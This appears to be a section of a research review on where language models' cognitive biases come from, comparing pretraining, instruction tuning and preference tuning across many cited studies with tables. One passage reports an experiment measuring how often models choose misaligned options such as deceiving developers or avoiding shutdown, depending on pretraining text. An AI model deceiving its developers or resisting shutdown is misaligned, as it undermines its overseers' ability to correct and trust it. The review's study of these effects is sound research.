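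| People choosing the certain option in each version | Shift in people | Shift at T = 0.5 | Shift if the model always gives the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 45% | 15 points | 29 points | 100 points |
| 90% and 70% | 20 points | 14 points | 0 points |

In the first row, the majority answer changes between the two versions, so a model that always gives the majority answer turns a modest human effect into the largest one possible. In the second row, the majority answer stays the same, so the model shows no effect, even though the human effect was larger than in the first row. A model could therefore exaggerate one bias and lack another even after copying both correctly.

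With only two options, this sharpening cannot reverse a bias. The formula then reduces to a statement about odds:

q / (1 − q) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/T)

Raising two positive numbers to the same positive power never changes which is larger. The model is therefore more likely to choose the certain option in whichever version made people more likely to choose it, or, at the extreme, equally likely to choose it in both. The drop in Jev's probabilities on the edited disease problem, for example, needs some other explanation.

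With three or more options, a reversal is possible. Here is another invented example, on a three-point scale where the human direction is upwards.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Mean | Likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 45% | 0% | 55% | 2.1 | 3 |
| Treatment | 0% | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 2 |

People's average rises by 0.2, which gives a signed score of +0.1. If a model has learned these percentages exactly but always gives the most likely answer, its answer drops from 3 to 2, for a score of −0.5. If it instead samples at T = 0.5, its average still falls slightly, from 2.20 to 2.16.

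The example depends on an unusual pattern: the control answers split into two groups, and the treatment answers cluster between them. This could happen on one item of a seven-point or eleven-point test, but is unlikely on most items. Sharpening is therefore a plausible explanation for occasional reversals but a poor one for a consistent reversal.

Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) provide a real counterpart in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*. They ran 14 social science experiments on GPT-4o and three small open models at several temperatures, with 1,000 responses each time. At the two lowest temperatures, 12 effect sizes exceeded 4, and the largest was 21.6. In the human replication project that the experiments came from, no effect size exceeded 2. As with GPT-4o's essays about Putin, some of this inflation comes from a smaller spread of answers.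 In three cases, however, changing only the temperature reversed a significant effect, and the reversed effect was also significant. A smaller spread cannot change the sign of an effect, so the order of the averages must have changed. Three cases across 14 experiments and four models suggest that such reversals are uncommon.

Relationships between a model's answers can also look stronger because the answers lack human noise. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) tested this with psychological questionnaires. The links among a model's answers were about 1.55 times as strong as those among people's. Adding random noise to the model's answers reduced the ratio to 1.12. Keeping only the more attentive people strengthened the human links by 8%, so careless respondents explain only a small part of the gap.

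Raising the temperature does not necessarily restore human variety. *B-score* (2025) reports that GPT-4o favoured 7 when asked for random digits, even at a temperature of 1.5. Training may already have narrowed the probabilities that temperature acts on. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) measured this narrowing in four versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, taken from successive stages of its training. They gave each version 4,442 prompts asking for an arbitrary choice, such as a random popular butterfly, and repeated each prompt 30 times. The pretrained version gave one answer more than 65% of the time on 17.8% of the prompts, and the final version did so on 51.5% at the same temperature.

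Some of this growth looks like sharpening, where tuning makes an already common answer more common. The pretrained model named the monarch butterfly 93% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version named it every time. In other cases, instruction tuning replaced the most common answer. The big cat the pretrained model most often named was the lion, at 31%, but after instruction tuning it was the tiger, at 87%.

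Vo and colleagues then placed each choice in 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Strong preferences that persisted across these situations were almost as common in the pretrained version (9.8% of prompts) as in the final one (12.6%). Choosing a monarch butterfly is not an error, so these preferences are not cognitive biases, but the results suggest that a model acquires many of its stable preferences from pretraining text and that later training adds much repetition that depends on the exact prompt.

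### Do biases follow the pretrained model?

If models copy biases from human text, the biases should depend mainly on pretraining, which supplies most of that text. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, using two older open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They measured 32 biases, 30 of them from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. The other two were the certainty effect, a preference for a sure outcome over a more valuable uncertain one, and belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether the argument is valid.

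To check how much chance matters, they first trained each model three times on the same instruction data, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the order of the training examples. Some biases barely changed, but others reversed direction. For example, OLMo's status quo scores were −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27, and T5's endowment scores were +0.34, −0.37 and −0.51. A reversal found in one released model may therefore be an accident of its training run. Such an accident could not explain why nearly all the models tested by Malberg and colleagues preferred change to the status quo. Averages over the three seeds were steadier, but they correlated only moderately with the scores of the developers' own versions, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

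The main experiment swapped the instruction data. OLMo's developers had used Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants, while T5's used Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues trained each model separately on Tulu-2 and on a reduced version of Flan, again with three seeds, which gave 12 models. The table shows average scores for four biases that illustrate different patterns.

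| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | +0.52 | +0.47 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| Endowment effect | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Loss aversion | +0.19 | −0.09 | +0.17 | −0.02 |

Framing and belief bias vary with the pretrained model and hardly change with the instruction data. Loss aversion varies with the instruction data instead. The endowment effect is negative in every column, but its size shows no consistent relationship to either.

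The researchers treated each model's scores on all 32 biases as a point in space and used the silhouette score to measure how well the points formed groups. The silhouette score runs from −1 to +1 and is positive when points are closer to their own group than to the other one. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. Only the pretraining result was statistically significant. When the researchers used scores for individual scenarios instead of one average per bias, pretraining gave 0.066 and instruction data gave 0.034, both significant.

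Pretraining therefore matters more than instruction data in this experiment, but 0.104 is a low silhouette score. Models with different pretraining were on average only about 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining, and the difference for instruction data was about 4%. Most of the variation among the 12 models followed neither grouping, which fits the large differences between seeds. The paper's conclusion that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases is right when pretraining is compared with instruction data, but it overstates pretraining's influence.

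OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the effect of pretraining may not come from the text. Itzhak and colleagues partly addressed this objection by analysing six models that other groups had built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are much more alike in design. Grouping these models by pretraining again worked better than grouping them by instruction data, with silhouette scores of 0.096 and 0.014 respectively. This is useful support, but there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so even the best possible grouping could not have reached the usual 5% significance level.

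Even if pretraining sets a bias, the model need not have copied it from people. Two models that had faithfully copied human judgment would show similar framing effects, but OLMo's was about four times as large as T5's. People also judge valid arguments more favourably when the conclusion is believable. T5 shared this bias and OLMo reversed it, for every seed and both sets of instruction data. OLMo's reversed bias therefore probably does come from pretraining, but simply copying people would have produced the opposite result.

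Pretraining may build general mechanisms that later training uses. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that pretrained models already contain the components that make chatbots follow misleading hints. Such mechanisms could produce a human-like bias on one test and a reversed bias on another, even if the model had never read an example of either.

### Copying from the prompt

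A model can also copy human behaviour described in its prompt. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested this in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and stated in the prompt that the two had exactly the same value but that people treated them differently, for example by preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units of either currency with equal probability.

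The models took the sure amount more often when it was in the popular currency. Their choice depended on popularity in 37.5% of sessions when the sure amount was 10 units and taking it lost no value, and still did in 17.0% when it was 5 units and taking it meant giving up half the value.

In the second experiment, the prompt's examples of people's choices were uninformative, because people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the currencies were equal. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and in every session GPT-4o inferred in its written answer that people liked Tenits more. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this illogical mimicry. But their prompt still began by stating that people treated the currencies differently, and a reader who trusts that sentence has some reason to take the examples as evidence of what the difference was. The study had no human participants,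 so we can't say whether people would have drawn the same conclusion.

In the third experiment, the models read about a fictitious study of coin-toss bets, each offering a gain of $6 against a loss of between $2 and $7. The study had either 10,583 participants or 43, and they were either loss-averse or unusually willing to gamble. λ measures how heavily losses count, with 1 meaning that losses and gains have equal weight. After reading about loss-averse people, GPT-4o had a λ of 1.26 for the large study and 1.22 for the small one. After reading about people who liked to gamble, its λ was 1.07 for both. Qwen's λ was 1.74 for both sizes after it read about loss-averse people. After it read about people who liked to gamble, its λ was 0.94 for the large study and 0.93 for the small one.

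The size of the study therefore made almost no difference. Yechiam and Tarabeih take this as a sign of shallow copying, since a small sample may misrepresent the population. But people also tend to trust small samples too much, so the models may have shown this human error while copying another.

In the last experiment, the models read one of three reviews of real studies on loss aversion before deciding on similar bets. The table compares the review with the highest estimate to the one with the lowest.

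| Review in the prompt | λ reported for people | GPT-4o, abstract only | GPT-4o, full paper | Qwen, abstract only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.52 | 1.17 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.05 |

GPT-4o came close to the estimate in whichever abstract it had read, although Brown and colleagues describe loss aversion as a bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that scientific papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies.

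A simpler explanation for a model matching its λ to the review is that it was following instructions, since the models were told to answer using only the information in the review. The control condition also counts against the broader conclusion that reading about loss aversion in training is enough to make a model loss-averse. GPT-4o had presumably seen many reports of loss aversion in training, and the average estimate of λ across the 150 studies reviewed by Brown and colleagues was 1.96. But when GPT-4o answered without a review in the prompt, its λ was only 1.09.

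The experiments show that a description of people's choices in the prompt can change a model's own choices, but copying from a prompt has limits. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) placed a user's message before a decision problem and varied which of nine biases the message expressed. If models simply copied the user, a message showing confirmation bias should have raised confirmation bias more than a message showing another bias would. They found no such effect in any of the eight models. In five models, biased messages led to slightly weaker biases than neutral messages did.

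The two sets of results are compatible, because a model may copy a pattern of answers without adopting the way of thinking behind it. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models records of choices between nearly the same options, whereas Weerasekara and colleagues put their messages before the question and its answer options.

### Copying in training

To show that models copy from their training text, researchers need to change the text and see whether the behaviour changes. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* for descriptions of AI. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems. They then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in situations where one of two options was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

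| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices (%) | Misaligned choices on questions with no matching documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| About 1% added text on badly behaved AI | 51 | 40 |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

Descriptions of AI behaviour clearly affected how the models behaved. Stories of good behaviour had a large effect that extended to new situations, while stories of bad behaviour had a small effect that did not.

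These results support the idea of copying in training, but they don't show that models copy human biases. They also suggest that a chatbot answering as an AI assistant may draw on what it has read about AI as well as about people. Fiction and journalism often portray AI as cold and calculating, and a model that copied this portrayal would be less biased than people but would still be imitating what it had read. The best test of the imitation hypothesis would be a similar experiment that trains models with and without text that shows framing effects. This would be expensive, because each model in this experiment took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip. The cost of pretraining kept Itzhak and colleagues from pretraining their own models.

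### Reading about biases

Models learn from writing that displays biases and from textbooks and papers about them. A textbook passage on the cab problem gives the answer most people choose and explains the right one. Bini and colleagues could classify answers as human-like or rational because the research literature contains both for each of their questions. Imitating this literature could therefore produce either answer, and we can't predict which from the imitation hypothesis alone.

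Labelling a judgment as an error may not stop a model from learning it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with beliefs about oneself in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They trained models on reactions to everyday events, written as if by someone who held a belief such as being incapable or unlovable. Afterwards, the models chose replies expressing that belief more often, even on kinds of question not covered in training. They also presented the same sentences as another person's thoughts, or as examples on a therapy worksheet.

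| Model | Own replies | Another person's thoughts | Worksheet examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0 | 16.5 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.2 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.9 | 15.4 | 11.6 |

The figures are increases in percentage points. Presenting the sentences as examples weakened the effect by 39% to 49% but did not remove it. A model may similarly learn some of a mistaken judgment from a textbook that quotes it. However, Wu and colleagues did not study cognitive biases, and they used fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

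Models may also learn from textbook accounts to exaggerate how biased people are. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) made 12 comparisons between a model's answers and people's, and people showed a bias in six. When the model was told neutrally to answer as a person, it showed a bias in all six of these and in three of the others. When it was told to act with human biases, it showed a bias in five of the six where people had not. It could evidently produce the expected errors on request, even where people did not make them. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) reports a similar exaggeration and raises the possibility that models imitate status quo bias well only because their training data contains many similar tasks.

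A model trained on many warnings that people cling too tightly to existing arrangements might learn to overcorrect, advising change more often than the facts justify. This would fit the preference for change that Malberg and colleagues found, but none of these experiments tested this explanation.

### The same answer by another route

A model that shares a human bias may have developed it independently rather than copied it. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* reported a possible example in GPT-3 in 2023. People take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together, and GPT-3 likewise assigned lower probabilities to its answers for close numbers. Its training data probably included papers about this effect, but the researchers thought it absurd to suppose that GPT-3 had turned a finding about reaction times into lower probabilities. Ordinary text does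 not offer an easy explanation either, because they expected writers to compare neighbouring numbers more often than distant ones. They suggested that GPT-3 had formed something like the mental number line that psychologists attribute to people.

Some effects in the same study ran opposite to the human pattern. GPT-3 was more confident about the order of neighbouring months than of distant ones. In two of the four anchoring tests, its estimates clearly moved away from the anchor. In one task, it estimated the length of a string of symbols after seeing one example labelled with its length. Its estimates averaged 45.8 after a shorter example and 42.0 after a longer one. Strings of symbols and their lengths are both rare in human writing, so GPT-3 probably had no human judgments to copy. These results come from one old model, but they show that a familiar test can produce a reversal in a task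 where imitation explains little.

Current models also reach human-like choices in different ways than people do. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some prompts described the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. According to the theory they tested, people who think of a purchase as a treat care more about quality and less about price, so they buy the better product.

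Every model chose the better product more often when the purchase was a treat, and the average model did so more than twice as often. The researchers then varied price and quality slightly to see how much each affected the choices of ten of the models. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type showed both of the predicted changes, close to the 25% expected by chance if each change were equally likely to go either way, independently of the other. The models' choices showed the human bias, but there was no consistent sign of the process that is supposed to cause it in people.

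We would expect roughly this from imitation, since people write about buying expensive jam as a treat far more often than about how much its price affected their decision. But it is not strong evidence for imitation, because human-like choices can also arise without human examples, as they did when the models tested by Horowitz and Plonsky mostly followed the last outcome.

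## What do instruction tuning and preference tuning change?

Instruction tuning trains a base model to imitate example answers, so the model may pick up the biases of whoever wrote them. Preference tuning rewards preferred answers without teaching the model how often people give each one, so it can push the model well beyond a human bias or in the opposite direction.

### How a reward can exaggerate or reverse a tendency

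In the usual form of preference tuning, developers maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A number called β sets the weight of the penalty. The ideal solution is a standard result:

tuned probability = base probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. (Real training only approximates this solution, and usually starts from an instruction-tuned model, not a base model.) With only two possible answers, the formula reduces to a statement about odds:

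tuned odds = base odds × exp(reward advantage / β)

The reward advantage is the reward for one answer minus the reward for the other. When β is small, even a slight advantage has a large effect. The two examples below use made-up numbers and β = 0.1.

Preference tuning can exaggerate a slight preference among raters. Suppose a base model recommends inaction 45% of the time, and the reward for inaction is 0.5 higher than the reward for action. The base odds of inaction are 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82. Tuning multiplies these odds by exp(5), about 148, which gives odds of 121, so the tuned model recommends inaction about 99% of the time. Developers commonly fit the reward so that an advantage of d means raters prefer that answer with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). An advantage of 0.5 then means that raters prefer inaction in only 62% of comparisons.

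Preference tuning can reverse a framing effect. Suppose a base model chooses the sure option 70% of the time when a problem describes gains and 30% of the time when it describes losses, a framing effect of +40 points. Raters reward caution by 0.2, but only when the problem mentions losses, perhaps because gambling with lives looks reckless. Under loss wording, the odds of choosing the sure option rise from 0.43 to 3.17, so the tuned model chooses it 76% of the time. The framing effect becomes 70 − 76 = −6 points.

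The reversal depends on the reward differing between the two wordings, as the table shows.

| Extra reward for the sure option | Chosen under gains (%) | Chosen under losses (%) | Framing effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | +40 |
| 0.2 under losses only | 70 | 76 | −6 |
| 0.2 under both | 95 | 76 | +19 |
| 0.5 under both | 99.7 | 98.5 | +1 |

An equal reward under both wordings multiplies both odds by the same factor, so it can nearly eliminate the framing effect but cannot reverse it. In this example, the effect reverses only if the reward advantage under losses exceeds the reward advantage under gains by more than 0.17. With β = 0.2, the threshold would be 0.34, and the same raters would have weakened the bias without reversing it. Raters who see only one version at a time would not notice the inconsistency.

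### Training that favours caution

Training a model to be harmless, helpful and honest can change decisions that have little to do with those qualities. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) fine-tuned the base version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on data meant to instill them. When asked about its attitude to risk, the base model mostly described itself as risk-neutral, but after training on all three qualities it gave risk-averse answers 98% of the time. It also invested less of an imaginary sum, and telling it to seek risk did not easily undo the change.

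The same training affected its forecasts. The models read companies' earnings calls and scored how much the companies were likely to invest. The average score was 0.124 for the base model, 0.050 after training on harmlessness alone, and 0.001 after training on all three qualities, and those last scores no longer predicted investment. This old experiment shows that a developer can change a model's financial judgment without intending to. It does not test the reward formula, because it used fine-tuning on a dataset, and caution is not in itself a cognitive bias.

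In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of chatbots' omission and yes-no biases. They compared the pretrained version of Llama 3.1, its chat version, and Centaur, a version fine-tuned instead on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chat version showed both biases strongly, while the other two did not.

Centaur is a useful control because it shows that further training does not always produce these biases, so the kind of training matters. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, blames efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should. But the study covers only one model family, and because Llama's chat version went through both instruction tuning and preference tuning, we cannot tell which stage was responsible.

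The result may also count against the imitation hypothesis. Omission bias is common in people, so a pretrained model that copied them well would probably show some. The pretrained Llama may have copied people poorly, or its answers may have been too noisy to reveal the bias. But Dolan reports that people did not show a strong omission bias in the study of everyday conflicts, so on some dilemmas there may have been little bias to copy.

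A reward for caution could explain omission bias, but it explains the lean towards "no" less convincingly. Huang points out that a model can answer "no" to both a question and its opposite because it favours the word "no", favours whichever option the prompt prints last, or tends to reject whatever the question proposes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of −0.91 without thinking consists of −0.70 for the word and −0.21 for the position. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, the model's preference between accepting and rejecting a proposal was +0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

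If training had rewarded this model for rejecting risky proposals, it should have kept rejecting them when the labels changed. Its "no" looks more like a habit of producing that word than a cautious judgment. But Huang tested no base models, so his results cannot show whether tuning created the habit. The yes-no bias in Llama's chat version could have any of the three causes.

### Biases that appear after instruction tuning

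*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic comparison of base and tuned models, tested models from the GPT-3, T5 and Mistral families for three biases, including the certainty effect and belief bias. The certainty effect appears when people choose between gambles. Many prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the second choice only multiplies both chances by four. The paper measured belief bias separately for valid and invalid arguments.

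The table shows how much more often each model chose the answer that the bias favours when the prompt contained the manipulation. A score of +0.24 means 24 percentage points more often.

| Model | Training | Certainty effect | Belief bias (valid) | Belief bias (invalid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | Base | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instruction tuning | +0.24 | +0.19 | +0.55 |
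| DaVinci-003 | Instruction and preference tuning | +0.67 | +0.21 | +0.65 |
| T5 | Base | +0.09 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | Instruction tuning | +0.17 | +0.50 | +0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instruction tuning | +0.29 | +0.26 | +0.31 |

The base models show almost no bias, but every tuned model shows all three effects in the human direction. The GPT models became better at judging arguments as their belief bias grew, so the bias did not reflect weaker reasoning overall. The certainty effect jumped from DaVinci-002 to DaVinci-003, which suggests that preference tuning strengthened it, but OpenAI did not publish exactly how the two models differed.

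The third bias, the decoy effect, gave mixed results. People choosing between two products tend to favor one of them more when a decoy is added that is clearly worse than that product but not clearly worse than the other. When the decoy was meant to favor the more expensive product, Flan-T5 apparently followed a simple rule of buying whatever cost the most, which produced a score of −0.18 that looks like a reversed bias. The model had chosen the more expensive product nearly every time before the decoy appeared, so its score had almost no room to rise, and it fell when the model sometimes bought a decoy that cost even more.

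More recently, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the base and chat versions of five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. The seven kinds of cue included a guess by the user, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, and a false record of the model's own earlier answer. The study counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue but gave the cued wrong answer with it.

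| Model family | Flips, base version | Flips, chat version (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 5,630 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 280 | 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | 3,680 |

Four of the five base models almost never followed the cues. The exception was Qwen. Its developers used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, so the base model may have picked up chatbot habits before any tuning. Gupta and colleagues mention this possibility but could not test it.

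OLMo-2's developers released a version of the model after each training stage, so the change can be traced to a particular stage. Among questions the model answered correctly without a cue, the flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base version to 57.7% after instruction tuning, the largest change measured between stages. In this model, therefore, susceptibility to hints came mainly from learning to imitate example answers, before any training that rewarded preferred answers.

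The researchers also examined a model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the moment of answering. They subtracted the average state when the chat version resists a cue from the average when it flips. This gives a direction, and a state's position along it helps predict whether the chat version will flip. They scored the predictions by the chance that a flipped case ranks above a resisted one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

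For the user's guess, the figure was 0.83 in the chat versions and 0.70 in the base versions, averaged over the four families other than Qwen. For five other cues, it averaged 0.73 in the chat versions and 0.54 in the base versions. The base models' internal states therefore contained some information about an explicit suggestion but very little about the other cues.

Gupta and colleagues say that tuning amplifies this internal signal three- to fivefold. However, they compare the chat versions with random directions and the base versions with the same questions without a cue, so the baselines differ. Measuring both as the distance above 0.5 gives an average increase of about 3.7-fold across the six cues, which supports their figure. But the signal grew only about 1.7-fold for the user's guess and nearly sixfold for the other cues. The direction explains only part of the behaviour, because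 removing it restored the correct answer in 7% to 20% of flipped cases.

### Are base models unbiased or just noisy?

A base model can score near zero without judging well. If nine-tenths of its answers depend on something irrelevant to the test, such as which option comes last, only the remaining tenth can reflect the manipulation. A true effect of +0.30 would then appear as +0.03, which is Mistral 7B's score for the certainty effect. GPT-3's base version did choose the last option almost every time in the decoy tests.

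Itzhak and colleagues also had to measure the two kinds of model differently. The base models often responded to a question with more questions, so the researchers compared the probabilities these models assigned to the possible answers. For the tuned models, they used the answers the models wrote.

When the prompt included examples of unrelated choices to make the format clearer, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one, the certainty effect in the base version of Mistral rose from 0.03 to 0.31. This was about the same as the tuned version had shown without examples, so instruction tuning may have revealed a bias in Mistral that pretraining had already created. The other base models' scores stayed low, so an unfamiliar format does not explain the general pattern.

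Noise is also a poor explanation for the results on misleading hints. A model that guessed at random among four options would switch to the cued answer on about a quarter of the questions it had answered correctly without the cue. The base version of OLMo-2 did so on only 5.3%. But a model that always chose the same letter would never switch, so this test would wrongly show it as perfectly resistant.

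The strongest evidence that base models' answers are not mostly random is how well they predict human decisions. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on how closely their probabilities tracked more than 10,000 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining over money. The base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons.

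Tuned models predicted people's choices better in simpler settings, beating untuned models by about four to one on single-round games and about two to one on choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues suggest that tuning moves models towards what people approve of and away from what they do. The two are often similar in a simple game, but over several rounds people retaliate and hold grudges, which tuned models predict less well. This could also explain how tuning might remove some human biases while adding others, because raters may approve of both careful arithmetic and excessive caution.

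When the study removed the structured format from its prompts, the base models put so little probability on the permitted answers that the results were unusable. It also excluded pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on those answers. A researcher who asked a base model the same questions in ordinary conversation might therefore find no human pattern, even though the model had learned one. We can't rule this out for the pretrained Llama in the study of moral dilemmas.

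### How this fits with the evidence for pretraining

Itzhak and colleagues concluded from their dataset swap that pretraining is the main source of biases, which may seem to conflict with the evidence that tuning brings out so many. One reason for the difference is that the swap covered only instruction tuning, using Flan, Tulu-2 and, for the models built by other groups, ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers describe no preference tuning, so their results can't show how much rewarding preferred answers changes a model.

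The swap also compared only models that had already been tuned, so it can show whether tuning on a different set of instructions changes a model's pattern of biases, but not how much bias appears when a base model is tuned on instructions at all. The belief bias scores for valid arguments show the difference. The last two columns are averages from the swap.

| Pretrained model | Base version | Developers' tuned version | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
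|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | +0.04 | −0.32 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5 | −0.03 | +0.50 | +0.08 | +0.10 |

The two models look almost the same before tuning, but afterward their biases differ in direction, and each model's bias keeps its direction whichever dataset the researchers use. Both sets of findings can therefore be right, since tuning made the bias visible and something about the pretrained model determined its direction.

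The study's main evidence is that models with the same pretraining have similar patterns across 32 biases, but this similarity doesn't show how much tuning changes the strength of any one bias. If tuning had doubled every score in every model, the models would still have grouped by pretraining in the same way. A developer who wanted to know why a chatbot's omission bias is so strong would therefore learn little from this grouping.

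Itzhak and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that pretraining creates a latent bias, which tuning then expresses. This fits the table, but they assumed the latent bias in their causal model and did not measure it inside the networks. The study of misleading hints examined the internals of base models and found little trace of most cues. This does not necessarily conflict with *Many Biases, One Circuit*, because a base model could contain the components for following hints without using them in response to a cue. But "latent bias" could then mean anything from a hidden preference to general machinery that tuning repurposes.

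### Has tuning overcorrected?

Kraishan suggests that heavy preference tuning caused the reversed biases he found. Some human-like errors had faded between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he proposes that later training continued the trend until the biases reversed. For loss aversion, he suggests that models trained to give rational answers may have learned to maximise the average payoff. He presents overcorrection as an interpretation of his data, not as a demonstrated mechanism.

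The reward formula allows overcorrection, but to reverse framing on his items, training would have to favour higher ratings specifically when the prompt gives a failure rate. Raters might conceivably reward answers that resist gloomy wording, but rewarding answers that ignore the wording would only bring the score to zero. His signs are probably the wrong way round, in which case there is no framing reversal to explain.

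OLMo's scores come closest to a recorded reversal during tuning. Its certainty effect went from 0.00 to −0.13, and its belief bias on valid arguments went from +0.04 to −0.32. But both scores started at about zero, so tuning did not overcorrect a human bias. The tuned version had received only instruction tuning, not preference tuning.

The second score may reflect something other than a reversed belief bias. On invalid arguments, the same model went from 0.00 to +0.53, which is strongly in the human direction. The test compares how often the model is correct on arguments about real things and on arguments about invented ones. A model that became more likely to answer "invalid" whenever an argument concerned real things would score lower on the valid arguments and higher on the invalid ones. This would produce both of OLMo's scores, whether or not the believability of the conclusions affected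 its answers.

A proper test of overcorrection would measure signed scores at every released stage of one model's training. If overcorrection is the cause, the score should be positive in the base version and become negative during preference tuning. If the score is already negative in the base version, the cause lies in pretraining. If it becomes negative during instruction tuning, the example answers are a more likely cause than the reward. No published study seems to have done this for the biases that Kraishan tested. The stage-by-stage results for OLMo-2 come closest, but they count only shifts towards a cue, so they would not show whether a model moved away from it.

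Such a test is practical because the intermediate versions of OLMo-2 and Olmo 3 are public. It would need to use the same method for reading answers at every stage and cover many scenarios per bias. It would also need several training runs, since changing only the random seed reversed some biases in the dataset swap.

Researchers could also test, without training a model, whether preference tuning can reverse a framing effect. Many developers use a separate reward model, trained on raters' choices, to score answers during preference tuning. Researchers could give an openly available reward model both wordings of a framing problem and compare how much more reward it gives the sure option than the gamble in each. If the difference is the same under both wordings, then according to the formula, training on that reward cannot reverse a two-option framing effect, however long it continues.

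## How much depends on the wording of the prompt?

A trained model's biases can still change with the wording of the prompt. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model never went along with a group's wrong answer when the prompt presented the exercise as a routine task, but it conformed 83% of the time when the prompt described the exercise as a conformity experiment. Other studies have found large effects from changing the letters that label the answers or the language of the question. Some reversed biases may therefore come from the form of the question.

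### Five experiments, with and without their names

Bose's benchmark, PsyAgentBench, reruns classic psychology experiments while varying three parts of the prompt independently. The prompt either names the experiment or describes an ordinary task. The content is either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure, such as a logistics failure instead of a disease outbreak. The prompt begins with a one-sentence agreeable persona (cooperative and keen on group harmony), a disagreeable one (sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others), or no persona. Together, these options make twelve versions of each experiment.

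The conformity test adapts Solomon Asch's study. Five scripted participants give the same wrong answer to an easy question about line lengths, and the model answers last. In another test, the model divides points between its own arbitrary group and a rival one. The other three tests cover framing, anchoring and sunk costs.

The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B without a persona. The human figures come from earlier research. An anchoring index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the model roughly repeated it.

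| Measure | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity rate | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Framing effect | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Anchoring index | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Sunk cost effect | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusals to divide points | – | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

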